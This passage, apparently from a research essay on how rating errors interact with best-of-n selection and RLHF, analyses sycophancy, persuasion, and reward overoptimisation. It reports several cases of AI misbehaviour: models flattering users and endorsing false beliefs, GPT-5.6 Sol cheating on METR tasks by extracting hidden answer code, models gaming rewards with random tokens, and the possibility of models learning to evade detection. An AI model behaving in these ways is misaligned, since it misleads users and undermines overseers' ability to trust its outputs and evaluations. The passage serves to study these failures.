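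More importantly for limited search, these models changed through many rounds of training. Picking the best of a few samples leaves the model unchanged, so the initial models in the table are a better guide to its effects. With two candidates and ties broken at random, the expected change in correctness is p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR), a gain of about 4 points on the reading task and 8 points on programs. With many candidates, the share of right answers approaches the share of approved outputs that are right, about 60% for reading and 54% for programs. These judges were poor raters, accepting between 30% and 47% of the initial models' wrong outputs, but choosing by their approval would still have improved quality.

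That is somewhat reassuring for people who sample from a model that nobody has trained on ratings. But Wen and colleagues call RLHF the most popular post-training method, and when someone draws ten answers from an RLHF-trained model, the base distribution is that model's output. If the training has already made wrong answers more convincing, those answers are among her candidates however few she draws. By the same formula, choosing between two of the trained models' outputs would gain about 3 points on programs and 1 point on reading with the general reward, but lose about 4 points with the task-specific reward.

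These figures probably make selection look better than it is, because they pool easy and hard questions. Judges are likely to approve more outputs on the easy questions, where more of the outputs are right. Selection may help even less on the reading task. The initial model answered B to almost nine questions in ten, so ten samples for a question would mostly argue for the same option. Picking the most convincing argument would then not make the answer any more likely to be right.

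## Agreement with the user

Suppose the tenant mistakenly tells the model that her landlord must return the deposit within a week, and asks for help writing a demand. A good answer has to correct her, but she will probably like an answer that accepts her deadline, even though it is a bad one. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief when it is false or unsound. It is a clear case of error that depends on true value, because endorsing the belief lowers V and can raise U.

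An answer that agrees with the user's belief is right about it only if the belief is true, so the relation between agreement and correctness depends on the user.

The rater described earlier can check a share k of outputs and judges the rest by a cue, which here is agreement with the user. If a prompt contains a false belief, and all the wrong answers agree with it while all the right ones correct it, she approves a share k of the right answers and 1 − k of the wrong ones. Her approval is therefore evidence against an answer when k is below 50%. If k is 20% and half of the model's answers are right, using her approval to choose between two answers lowers the share of right answers from 50% to 35%.

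On prompts where the user is right, this rater makes no mistakes. If users are right four times out of five, she approves 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones overall. These averages make her look like a good rater and hide the harm she does on the one prompt in five where the user is wrong.

### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether real ratings are higher for responses that agree with the user. They first showed that five assistants of the time were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 admitted to a mistake on 42% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 98%, often after a correct answer. Those models are long out of date, and the paper's analysis of the ratings is more directly relevant to premise 3.

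The ratings were 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression predicted from these labels which response the human rater preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

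Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted whether an answer was preferred, though assertiveness predicted more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The regression estimates each feature's effect with the others held fixed, but when the user's belief is false, an answer that matches it is also less truthful. Such an answer gains from one feature and loses from the other, and the regression alone doesn't determine which effect is larger for a given answer.

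Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The sycophantic replies were very persuasive, because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored them above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

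Crowd-workers also compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers couldn't look anything up, and they were not the users who held the beliefs.

These comparisons are a severe test because nobody searched thousands of samples for the most appealing correction. The hardest misconceptions are also the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, and some are debatable, such as the claim that learning music helps boost your thinking. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the 266 misconceptions may be true.

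If a share p of the model's answers agree with the user, and the reward model scores an agreeing answer above a correcting one with probability q, then picking the higher-scoring of two answers (best-of-2) changes the share that agree by p(1 − p)(2q − 1). If half the answers agree at first, q = 0.95 raises the share to 72.5%, while q = 0.45 lowers it to 47.5%. The same reward model could therefore make sycophancy much more common or slightly less common, depending on whether the model explains its corrections.

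When Sharma and colleagues ran best-of-n on ordinary samples, with n up to 32, it reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. The model less often adopted a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and less often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The same reward model, when prompted to value truthfulness, consistently selected less sycophantic answers. In a harder test, they sampled 4,096 candidates per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic. A perfect selector would have chosen a sycophantic answer on about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, but the Claude 2 reward model did so on about 75%, so on roughly half of them it chose a sycophantic answer when at least one truthful answer was available.

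During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what they liked. It was already sycophantic when this stage began, so Sharma and colleagues think earlier training probably contributed.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 open checkpoints from successive stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. Post-training includes imitation of example answers as well as training on preferences, so this result doesn't show that ratings alone cause the behavior.

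### From comparisons to a more agreeable model

Shapira and colleagues, whose covariance formula for best-of-n appeared earlier, work out when optimising a reward makes sycophancy more common. Take one prompt with a false belief, and suppose that a share p of the base model's answers agree with it and the rest correct it. Let m₁ be the average RLHF weight, exp(U/β), among agreeing answers and m₀ the average among correcting ones. After training, the share that agree is

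p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

Training therefore increases sycophancy on this prompt exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

Under weak optimisation, the drift penalty β is large and exp(U/β) is close to 1 + U/β. The change in the share that agree is then approximately

p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers) / β.

The answers that score higher on average become more common. Because of the factor p(1 − p), almost nothing changes if the model already corrects the user nearly every time. Shapira and colleagues expect this when a model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. But Yao and colleagues found that when an objection names an alternative answer, most post-trained models give up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A model that can answer correctly on its own may therefore still agree with the user often enough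 for selection to make agreement more common.

Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 and occasionally score much higher. If 5% of the correcting answers score 4, agreeing answers still have the higher average, 1 against 0.2. Light training (β = 2) therefore raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 56%. Stronger training lowers it to 42% at β = 1 and 5% at β = ½, because the few excellent corrections get much more of the weight.

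In the same example, best-of-n raises the share of selected answers that agree with the user from 50% to 73% with two candidates and 86% with five. The share then falls to 78% with ten candidates, 50% with about 27, and 8% with a hundred. It can instead fall first and then rise when corrections score higher on average but a few agreeing answers have the highest scores of all.

The gap in average score between agreeing and correcting answers comes from the human comparisons. Reward models are commonly fitted to these with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. With unlimited data, and raters whose choices fit the model, d equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first answer. The gap is then the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, taken over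 all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer.

The agreeing answer's win rate doesn't determine the sign of this gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, so light training would make the model agree slightly less. Best-of-2 would increase agreement because 90% of agreeing answers outscore every correction. A model that agreed half the time would then agree 70% of the time.

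If the reward model can't reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, the link between those preferences and the gap weakens. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers still score higher on average if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's error. This requirement can be demanding. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model is off by an average of five percentage points on mixed pairs, the guarantee applies only if the average log-odds is above 0.56. That corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing answer about 64% of the time.

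Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's false belief. Shared beliefs should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent people, but they didn't test this.

### Which answers real reward models favour

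Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts were factual questions in which the user either tentatively suggested an answer or challenged the model's previous one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then compared the two groups' average scores.

The agreeing responses scored higher on average than the correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and lower on the rest. The share on which they scored higher was similar for all three reward models, and slightly larger when the user challenged a previous answer.

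They then used best-of-n on a different model, which had been trained on example answers but not with reinforcement learning. They didn't instruct it to agree or disagree. As n grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. The overall effect of selection therefore depends on the size of each change and on how many prompts of each kind users write. An RLHF-trained version of the model was more sycophantic than the original, but the two differ by a whole training run, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

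The model was following instructions when it produced the 128 responses used to measure the gap, so they don't show its natural behaviour. One instruction was to support the user's stance and never acknowledge that it could be wrong, and the other was to put factual accuracy first. The two groups of responses may therefore also differ in warmth, hedging or length, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect style. For some of the prompts, agreement is also harmless or even right. In one variant the user suggests the correct answer, and in one published example the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

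The 30 to 40% figure is a rough estimate for these reward models and prompts. The best-of-n result is stronger evidence, because gaps measured on instructed responses predicted the direction of change in natural ones.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. On prompts with a false belief, it subtracts an amount λ from the score of every agreeing answer. This multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β), so the penalty that exactly cancels the increase in sycophancy is

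λ = β · log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example where training at β = 2 raised agreement from 50% to 56%, the penalty is about 0.45 points and brings agreement back to 50%.

This method keeps the model closer, in KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would have produced than any other way to stop training from increasing sycophancy. It doesn't change the relative probabilities among agreeing answers or among correcting ones. But it only prevents an increase, so a base model that agrees with half of all false beliefs will still do so after training. Calculating λ for every prompt would be impractical, but Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs.

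They didn't test the penalty themselves. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

The penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement, such as another language model or a classifier that reads the first model's activations. Shapira and colleagues warn that any such detector will make mistakes and that training against it may exploit those mistakes. Users often imply their beliefs, and a model can endorse a belief softly, for instance by mentioning only the facts that support it. If the detector misses soft endorsement, the penalty makes open agreement less rewarding but leaves soft endorsement as rewarding as before. The corrected score then has its largest errors on sycophantic answers that endorse the user's belief softly.

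The penalty also requires somebody to know which beliefs are false. If it were applied to every prompt, it would penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right. Developers may not be able to tell a misconception from a fact on the prompts where raters can't.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

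OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable responses. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

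Offline evaluations before release generally looked good, but none of those that could have affected the launch tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched it. The company later said this was the wrong call.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update had trained the model to improve that same kind of feedback. If users overvalue agreement in their ratings, the training signal and the trial share the error. The launch was also a choice between just two models, the old one and the new one. However long the training had been, this last step was about as limited as a search can be, and OpenAI still chose the model it soon judged to be worse.

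The episode is weaker evidence about cause. OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed, and the update also altered how the model used memory and fresh data. The episode shows that a worse model can get good ratings in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but not how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

### How people rate answers about their own conduct

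In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured agreement about what people had done rather than about facts. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts, and statements about harmful actions. Another language model judged whether each response affirmed the user's action, and the affirmation rates exclude responses that neither affirmed nor rejected it.

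Averaged over the three sets, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the figures for requests for advice show differences from a human rate of 39%. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and included only posts where the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also affirmed 47% of the harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

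The Decoder quotes one exchange from the study, in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply was that you take your rubbish home when there are no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being the person in the wrong in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed their conduct or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 people talked to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model about a real conflict of their own.

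After sycophantic replies, participants felt more in the right, by roughly 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. If the community's verdict is right, the worse replies got the higher ratings, so using ratings to choose between the two replies would select the worse one.

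Sharma's crowd-workers mostly preferred corrections, while these participants preferred agreement. That fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts but doesn't test it, because the crowd-workers were judging facts about the world and the participants were judging their own behaviour. Nobody varied who did the rating while keeping the question the same.

### Whether agreement is part of the value

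People may rate agreeable answers highly because they value agreement, in which case some of what looks like error is true value. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, but no research on how people perceive it. They also found it hard to separate sycophancy from related concepts. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI describes being supportive as a desirable quality that can have side effects, and says that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

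The objection is partly right. Suppose an answer that accepts the tenant's false deadline has a true value V of 3 for its advice and a proxy score of 8, while one that corrects her has a V of 7 and a score of 6. If being agreed with is worth s points to her, the agreeing answer's V rises to 3 + s, and its error shrinks from 5 to 5 − s. The correction still has the higher V until s reaches 4, so a modest change in how we define V changes the size of the error but not which answer is better.

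For the tenant, s is probably small, because the pleasure of being agreed with won't last past the landlord's reply. It may be large for someone who wants comfort after a loss, and the user who suggested blue has no false belief to correct. Counting every affirmation as an error would therefore overstate the problem, especially for personal advice, where there is often no verdict to check against. Even Sharma and colleagues say that how far a model should defer to a user who challenges it is a nuanced question.

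When a user asks about a quarrel, their satisfaction also leaves out the other person, who doesn't rate the answer and may not get an apology because of it. Users may also value different things at different times, since they rate a reply before they have acted on it. A thumbs-up records how the answer felt, and OpenAI has criticized short-term feedback for missing how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

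Much of what people want from a supportive answer may not require false agreement. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of the replies separately from whether the replies affirmed the user. Affirmation made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, while warmth had no significant effect on either. A definition of V can therefore count kindness as a merit and endorsing a false belief as a fault, but a rater who gives one overall mark will have trouble judging the two separately.

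## Whether errors grow as systems become more capable

Many of the experiments described so far used models that are now years old. Stronger models may have eased the problem or made it worse, and it is easy to confuse three claims about them:

1. Stronger models make fewer mistakes.
2. The mistakes they still make are harder to spot.
3. Misleading outputs, meaning wrong ones that the rater accepts, are a larger share of everything they produce.

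The share of outputs that mislead a rater is (1 − p)·FPR, where p is the share of outputs that are right and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs she accepts. The share that mislead her can therefore fall while the false positive rate rises. Suppose an older model gets 40 answers in 100 wrong. Thirty of the mistakes are blatant, and the rater accepts 10% of those. Ten are subtle, and she accepts 80% of those, so she accepts 11 wrong answers in total. A newer model gets only 10 wrong, 2 blatantly and 8 subtly, and at the same rates she accepts 6.6 on average. She is misled less often, but her false positive rate has risen from 28% to 66%.

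In this example, the improvement removed the blatant mistakes first, as we might expect if developers mostly fix what they can see. None of the remaining mistakes became harder to spot.

| | Wrong answers per 100 | Wrong answers accepted | False positive rate | Gain in right answers from best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 11 | 28% | 15 points |
| Newer model, same questions | 10 | 6.6 | 66% | 2 points |
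| Newer model, harder questions | 40 | 26 | 66% | 6 points |

In the last row, people have given the newer model harder work until it is wrong as often as the older one was, but its mix of mistakes is still the new one. Misleading answers are then more than twice as common as with the older model. The gains assume that the rater accepts 90% of right answers and that every question has the mix of answers in its row. Selection still helps in all three cases, but less when more of the mistakes are subtle.

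### Wrong answers in place of refusals

The best-known study of people checking larger models' answers is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, all from before 2024, on tasks ranging from addition and anagrams to graduate-level science. They sorted responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where an avoidant response declines the question or doesn't amount to an answer.

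Larger models trained to follow instructions were right more often. They also avoided far fewer questions (GPT-4 avoided almost none) and often gave plausible wrong answers instead. Avoidance rarely increased as much as difficulty did, so users couldn't rely on a model to decline questions it couldn't answer. Instruction training usually penalised hedging, which may explain part of this, but the share of wrong answers also increased with computing power among models without such training.

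A rater is unlikely to mistake a refusal for a right answer, so a model that refuses less can mislead the rater more often even as it becomes more accurate. Suppose an early model answers 30 questions in 100 correctly, refuses 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a later one answers 60 correctly, refuses 5 and gets 35 wrong. If the rater accepts 40% of wrong answers from either model and no refusals, the wrong answers it accepts rise from 8 to 14 in 100, even though the later model's wrong answers are no more convincing.

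Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether outputs were correct. Participants rarely accepted wrong answers on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. On the other tasks, they often accepted wrong answers even to easy questions. They could tell which questions were hard but didn't reject more of the answers to them.

These results are broken down by difficulty, not by model, so they don't establish that people miss more of a larger model's mistakes. Most participants weren't experts, and the study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Wen and colleagues did find that people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after the model was trained, but they compared two versions of the same model, so their result doesn't show an effect of size either. It is plausible that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot,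 but neither study tests this directly.

### Persuasion and accuracy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in about 19,000 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader by text, and rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after coaching from a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths. The effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points about five to ten months later.

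Persuasiveness is not itself rating error. Someone who comes to support a policy after hearing true and relevant arguments hasn't misjudged anything, and these participants reported their own opinions rather than marking answers right or wrong.

Listeners' failure to notice inaccurate claims is more relevant to premise 3. The number of checkable claims a persuader made accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". In the cue model, k was low and the volume of facts served as a cue. That alone doesn't make persuasive messages less accurate than others. The AI systems ranged from more accurate on average than the human persuaders to much less accurate.

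*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people and checks of more than 466,000 claims. When open models of different sizes received the same conversational training, a tenfold increase in computing power made a model about 1.8 points more persuasive. The larger models were also more accurate, so increasing size alone didn't make models more persuasive at the expense of accuracy.

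Selecting replies for persuasion made them less accurate. A reward model was trained to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, open models wrote 12 candidate replies, and the one with the highest prediction was sent. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The loss in accuracy is small, but best-of-12 selection moves each reply no more than about 1.6 nats from the base distribution. Over seven turns, the average conversation length, that adds up to at most about 11 nats, roughly as far as Hilton and Gao had typically seen reinforcement learning go.

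Larger losses of accuracy came from prompts and from developers' own training. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the conditions that persuaded people most, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. Conversations in the most persuasive conditions therefore contained more than six inaccurate claims each, compared with about one across all conditions.

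The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims. Telling a model to use fabricated information produced more inaccurate claims but didn't make it significantly more persuasive. So a rater who rewards arguments dense with factual claims can end up with more falsehoods without preferring them.

### Tests that a capable model can exploit

A model can't persuade an automatic test, but a capable one may find a way to pass it without doing the work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw this in June when it was estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that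 gave the expected answer.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

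A run that copies the expected answer gets full marks without doing the work, so the score's error is as large as the scale allows. A weaker model would miss many of the bugs that make this possible, which is a reason to expect such errors to grow with capability. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of software. But a single model doesn't establish a trend, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat.

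### AI judges that make the same mistakes

An AI judge that tends to get the same questions wrong as the model it judges will probably accept the wrong answers that are most important to catch.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models and for models with the same developer or architecture.

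Faulty answer keys could exaggerate such a trend. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on most of the older benchmarks it examined, the majority of models' apparent mistakes were really faults in the questions or the key. When the key is wrong, two accurate models are both marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Suppose a four-option test has a wrong key for 2% of its questions, and two models make unrelated mistakes. If each model is truly wrong on 30% of the questions, they choose the same answer in 38% of the cases where the key marks both wrong, and this share rises to 96% if each is truly wrong on only 2%.

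This extreme example shows how large the distortion could get, not how large it was in either study. Almost every model still made real mistakes on the cleaned benchmarks. More recent work also finds shared mistakes when models act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. With n judges and an average correlation ρ, the panel carries as much information as

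n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which for these ten is about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the figure above 1/ρ, or 4.8. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised "decision models" that grade work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and the overlap persisted with each vendor's more expensive models. The cause may be shared training or unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, but the data can't distinguish between the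 two.

In best-of-n, unanimous approval from a panel of judges can be weak evidence that an answer is correct, because a wrong answer that appeals to all of them will still rank first, no matter how many judges vote.

### Larger reward models and larger policies

The experiment by Gao and colleagues is the main older evidence that better raters withstand more optimisation. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate one with 6 billion, whose scores they treated as the truth. For best-of-n, the true score followed the curve

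d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the peak came at 19 candidates, for example, selection would do net harm only beyond about 8,000. Larger reward models reached higher peaks.

When α is positive, the formula always predicts a gain at first, so it can't describe the proxies in Khalaf and colleagues' experiment that did harm from the start.

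Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of policy (the model that writes the outputs), one with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. The divergence at which the true score peaked and the gap between proxy and true score were almost the same for both, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more.

Later results are less uniform. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied the effect of training data, using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true scores. The highest true score that selection could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. Under the paper's theoretical bound, increasing M from 300,000 to 3 million raises the greatest possible gain by only about 8%, even if every comparison is relevant. The same pattern held for proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion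 parameters, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether larger proxies are harder to exploit. The theory treats mistaken labels as random noise, so it doesn't cover raters who favour a particular kind of wrong answer.

Increasing a model's size seems to reduce some faults but not others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. But *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one altered to exploit the scorer. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. Overall, the eight models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs, but in the "hedge stripping" category, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred it only 21% of the time and an 8-billion-parameter one 40%. The models come from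 different families, so differences in training may have hidden a benefit of size.

In newer experiments on larger policies, the results also depend on the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The weaker of its two reward designs favored the wrong outputs at every size. Under the better one, the rate of reward hacking fell to 11.9% for the largest model. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with 14 and 30 billion parameters both got worse after the second round of training. The smaller model's reward fell along with its quality, while the larger model's reward rose as it produced random tokens and stray Korean text. The reward model overrated this text, but a person would have spotted the problem at once.

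### Cheap, costly and impossible checks

The evidence fits together better when we separate tasks by how hard the outputs are to check.

Greater capability mostly helps when outputs are easy to check. A program that checks formal proofs accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a confident tone can't make it accept an invalid step. Unless the checker has a bug, the remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant, which a person has to check by reading it. Software tests are also easy to run, but they cover only some of what a program should do. METR's results show that the tests also need protection from the model being tested. With these precautions, a stronger model's outputs contain fewer mistakes, and the checker's false positive rate is unlikely to rise.

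Many tasks are hard but not impossible to check, and on these, helping the rater can offset the growth in subtle mistakes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable model. On a timed reading test, they scored 86% at best, while the model alone scored 66%. People without a time limit scored higher still. Assisted people's confidence matched their accuracy less well than unaided people's did on exam questions, but better on the reading test.

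*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports on AI-assisted social science projects in which a person had to approve the work at certain points. These checkpoints sharply reduced critical failures, most of all on a historical dataset that the published literature seldom covers. Whether a design can support a causal claim is harder to judge than whether an analysis is feasible, and a substantial share of the projects still failed on it.

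In the cue model, assistance raises k, the share of outputs the rater can check. If the assistant makes some of the same mistakes as the model under review, k rises mainly for the mistakes they don't share. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify which errors the judges share before relying on their votes.

Careful checking may also be more useful for correcting training examples than for comparing outputs. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) simulated unreliable supervision and found that training on comparisons between outputs stopped working when the comparisons were unreliable. Using the feedback to correct the training examples continued to improve the model.

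Where no one can check, k is zero and approval depends entirely on cues. Nobody can measure whether those cues are more common among right outputs or wrong ones, because that would require knowing which outputs are right. A fall in detected faults could then mean either that there are fewer faults or that more go undetected. METR makes a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

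Some outputs that nobody can check today can be checked later, when a forecast comes due or the landlord replies. These checks come too late to help choose among the ten answers, but a record of them would show how often the rater had approved wrong answers.

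## What limited search still guarantees

Limited search still gives some protection even if raters favour confident, flattering or subtle mistakes. A rater who sees ten answers can only choose one of those ten. If the model almost never writes a certain kind of answer, she will almost never get the chance to pick it, however her errors are related to true value.

### At most n times the base level

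Take any measure of harm that is never negative, such as 1 for a disastrous output and 0 for every other. The chosen output is one of the n candidates, so its harm can't exceed the total harm of all n. Each candidate is a draw from the base distribution, so that total is, on average, n times the harm of a single draw. Therefore

expected harm after best-of-n ≤ n × expected harm in the base distribution.

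This argument doesn't depend on the score, so the bound holds even if the rater deliberately picks the most harmful candidate. The multiplier n·F(U)ⁿ⁻¹ gives the same bound because F(U) is at most 1, so selection makes any output at most n times as likely.

If one output in a million is a disaster and someone chooses among a hundred, the chance of choosing a disaster is at most one in ten thousand. Now suppose one answer in ten is misleading, like the brisk one about the deposit, and the rater chooses among ten. The bound is then 10 × 0.1, or 100%, which rules nothing out. The exact worst case is the 65% from the earlier table, where the rater always ranked misleading answers first.

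The bound is just as weak for average quality. If a model's answers deserve 5.5 out of 10 on average, they fall 4.5 points short of perfect. Choosing between two answers could at worst double that shortfall to 9, leaving an average of 1. So the guarantee is useful only against harms that are already rare.

The guarantee also requires knowing that disasters are rare. If an inspector checks N random outputs and finds no disaster, she can be 95% confident that the base frequency is below about 3/N. After 300 clean outputs, that limit is 1%, which is too high to give a useful bound at n = 100. To establish a frequency below one in a million, she would need about three million clean outputs.

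The factor n applies to a single choice. In the persuasion experiment described earlier, the system chose among 12 replies at every turn, and conversations averaged seven turns. A harm that builds up over the whole conversation, such as gradually talking somebody into a bad decision, could become up to 12⁷ (about 36 million) times as likely.

The bound also does not cover harm that RLHF or other training has already built into the base distribution. RLHF has a similar bound when scores are limited to a range of R points, because the ideal solution makes no output more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was before RLHF. With a range of ten points, that factor is 2.7 for β = 10 and about 22,000 for β = 1.

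### Quantilizers

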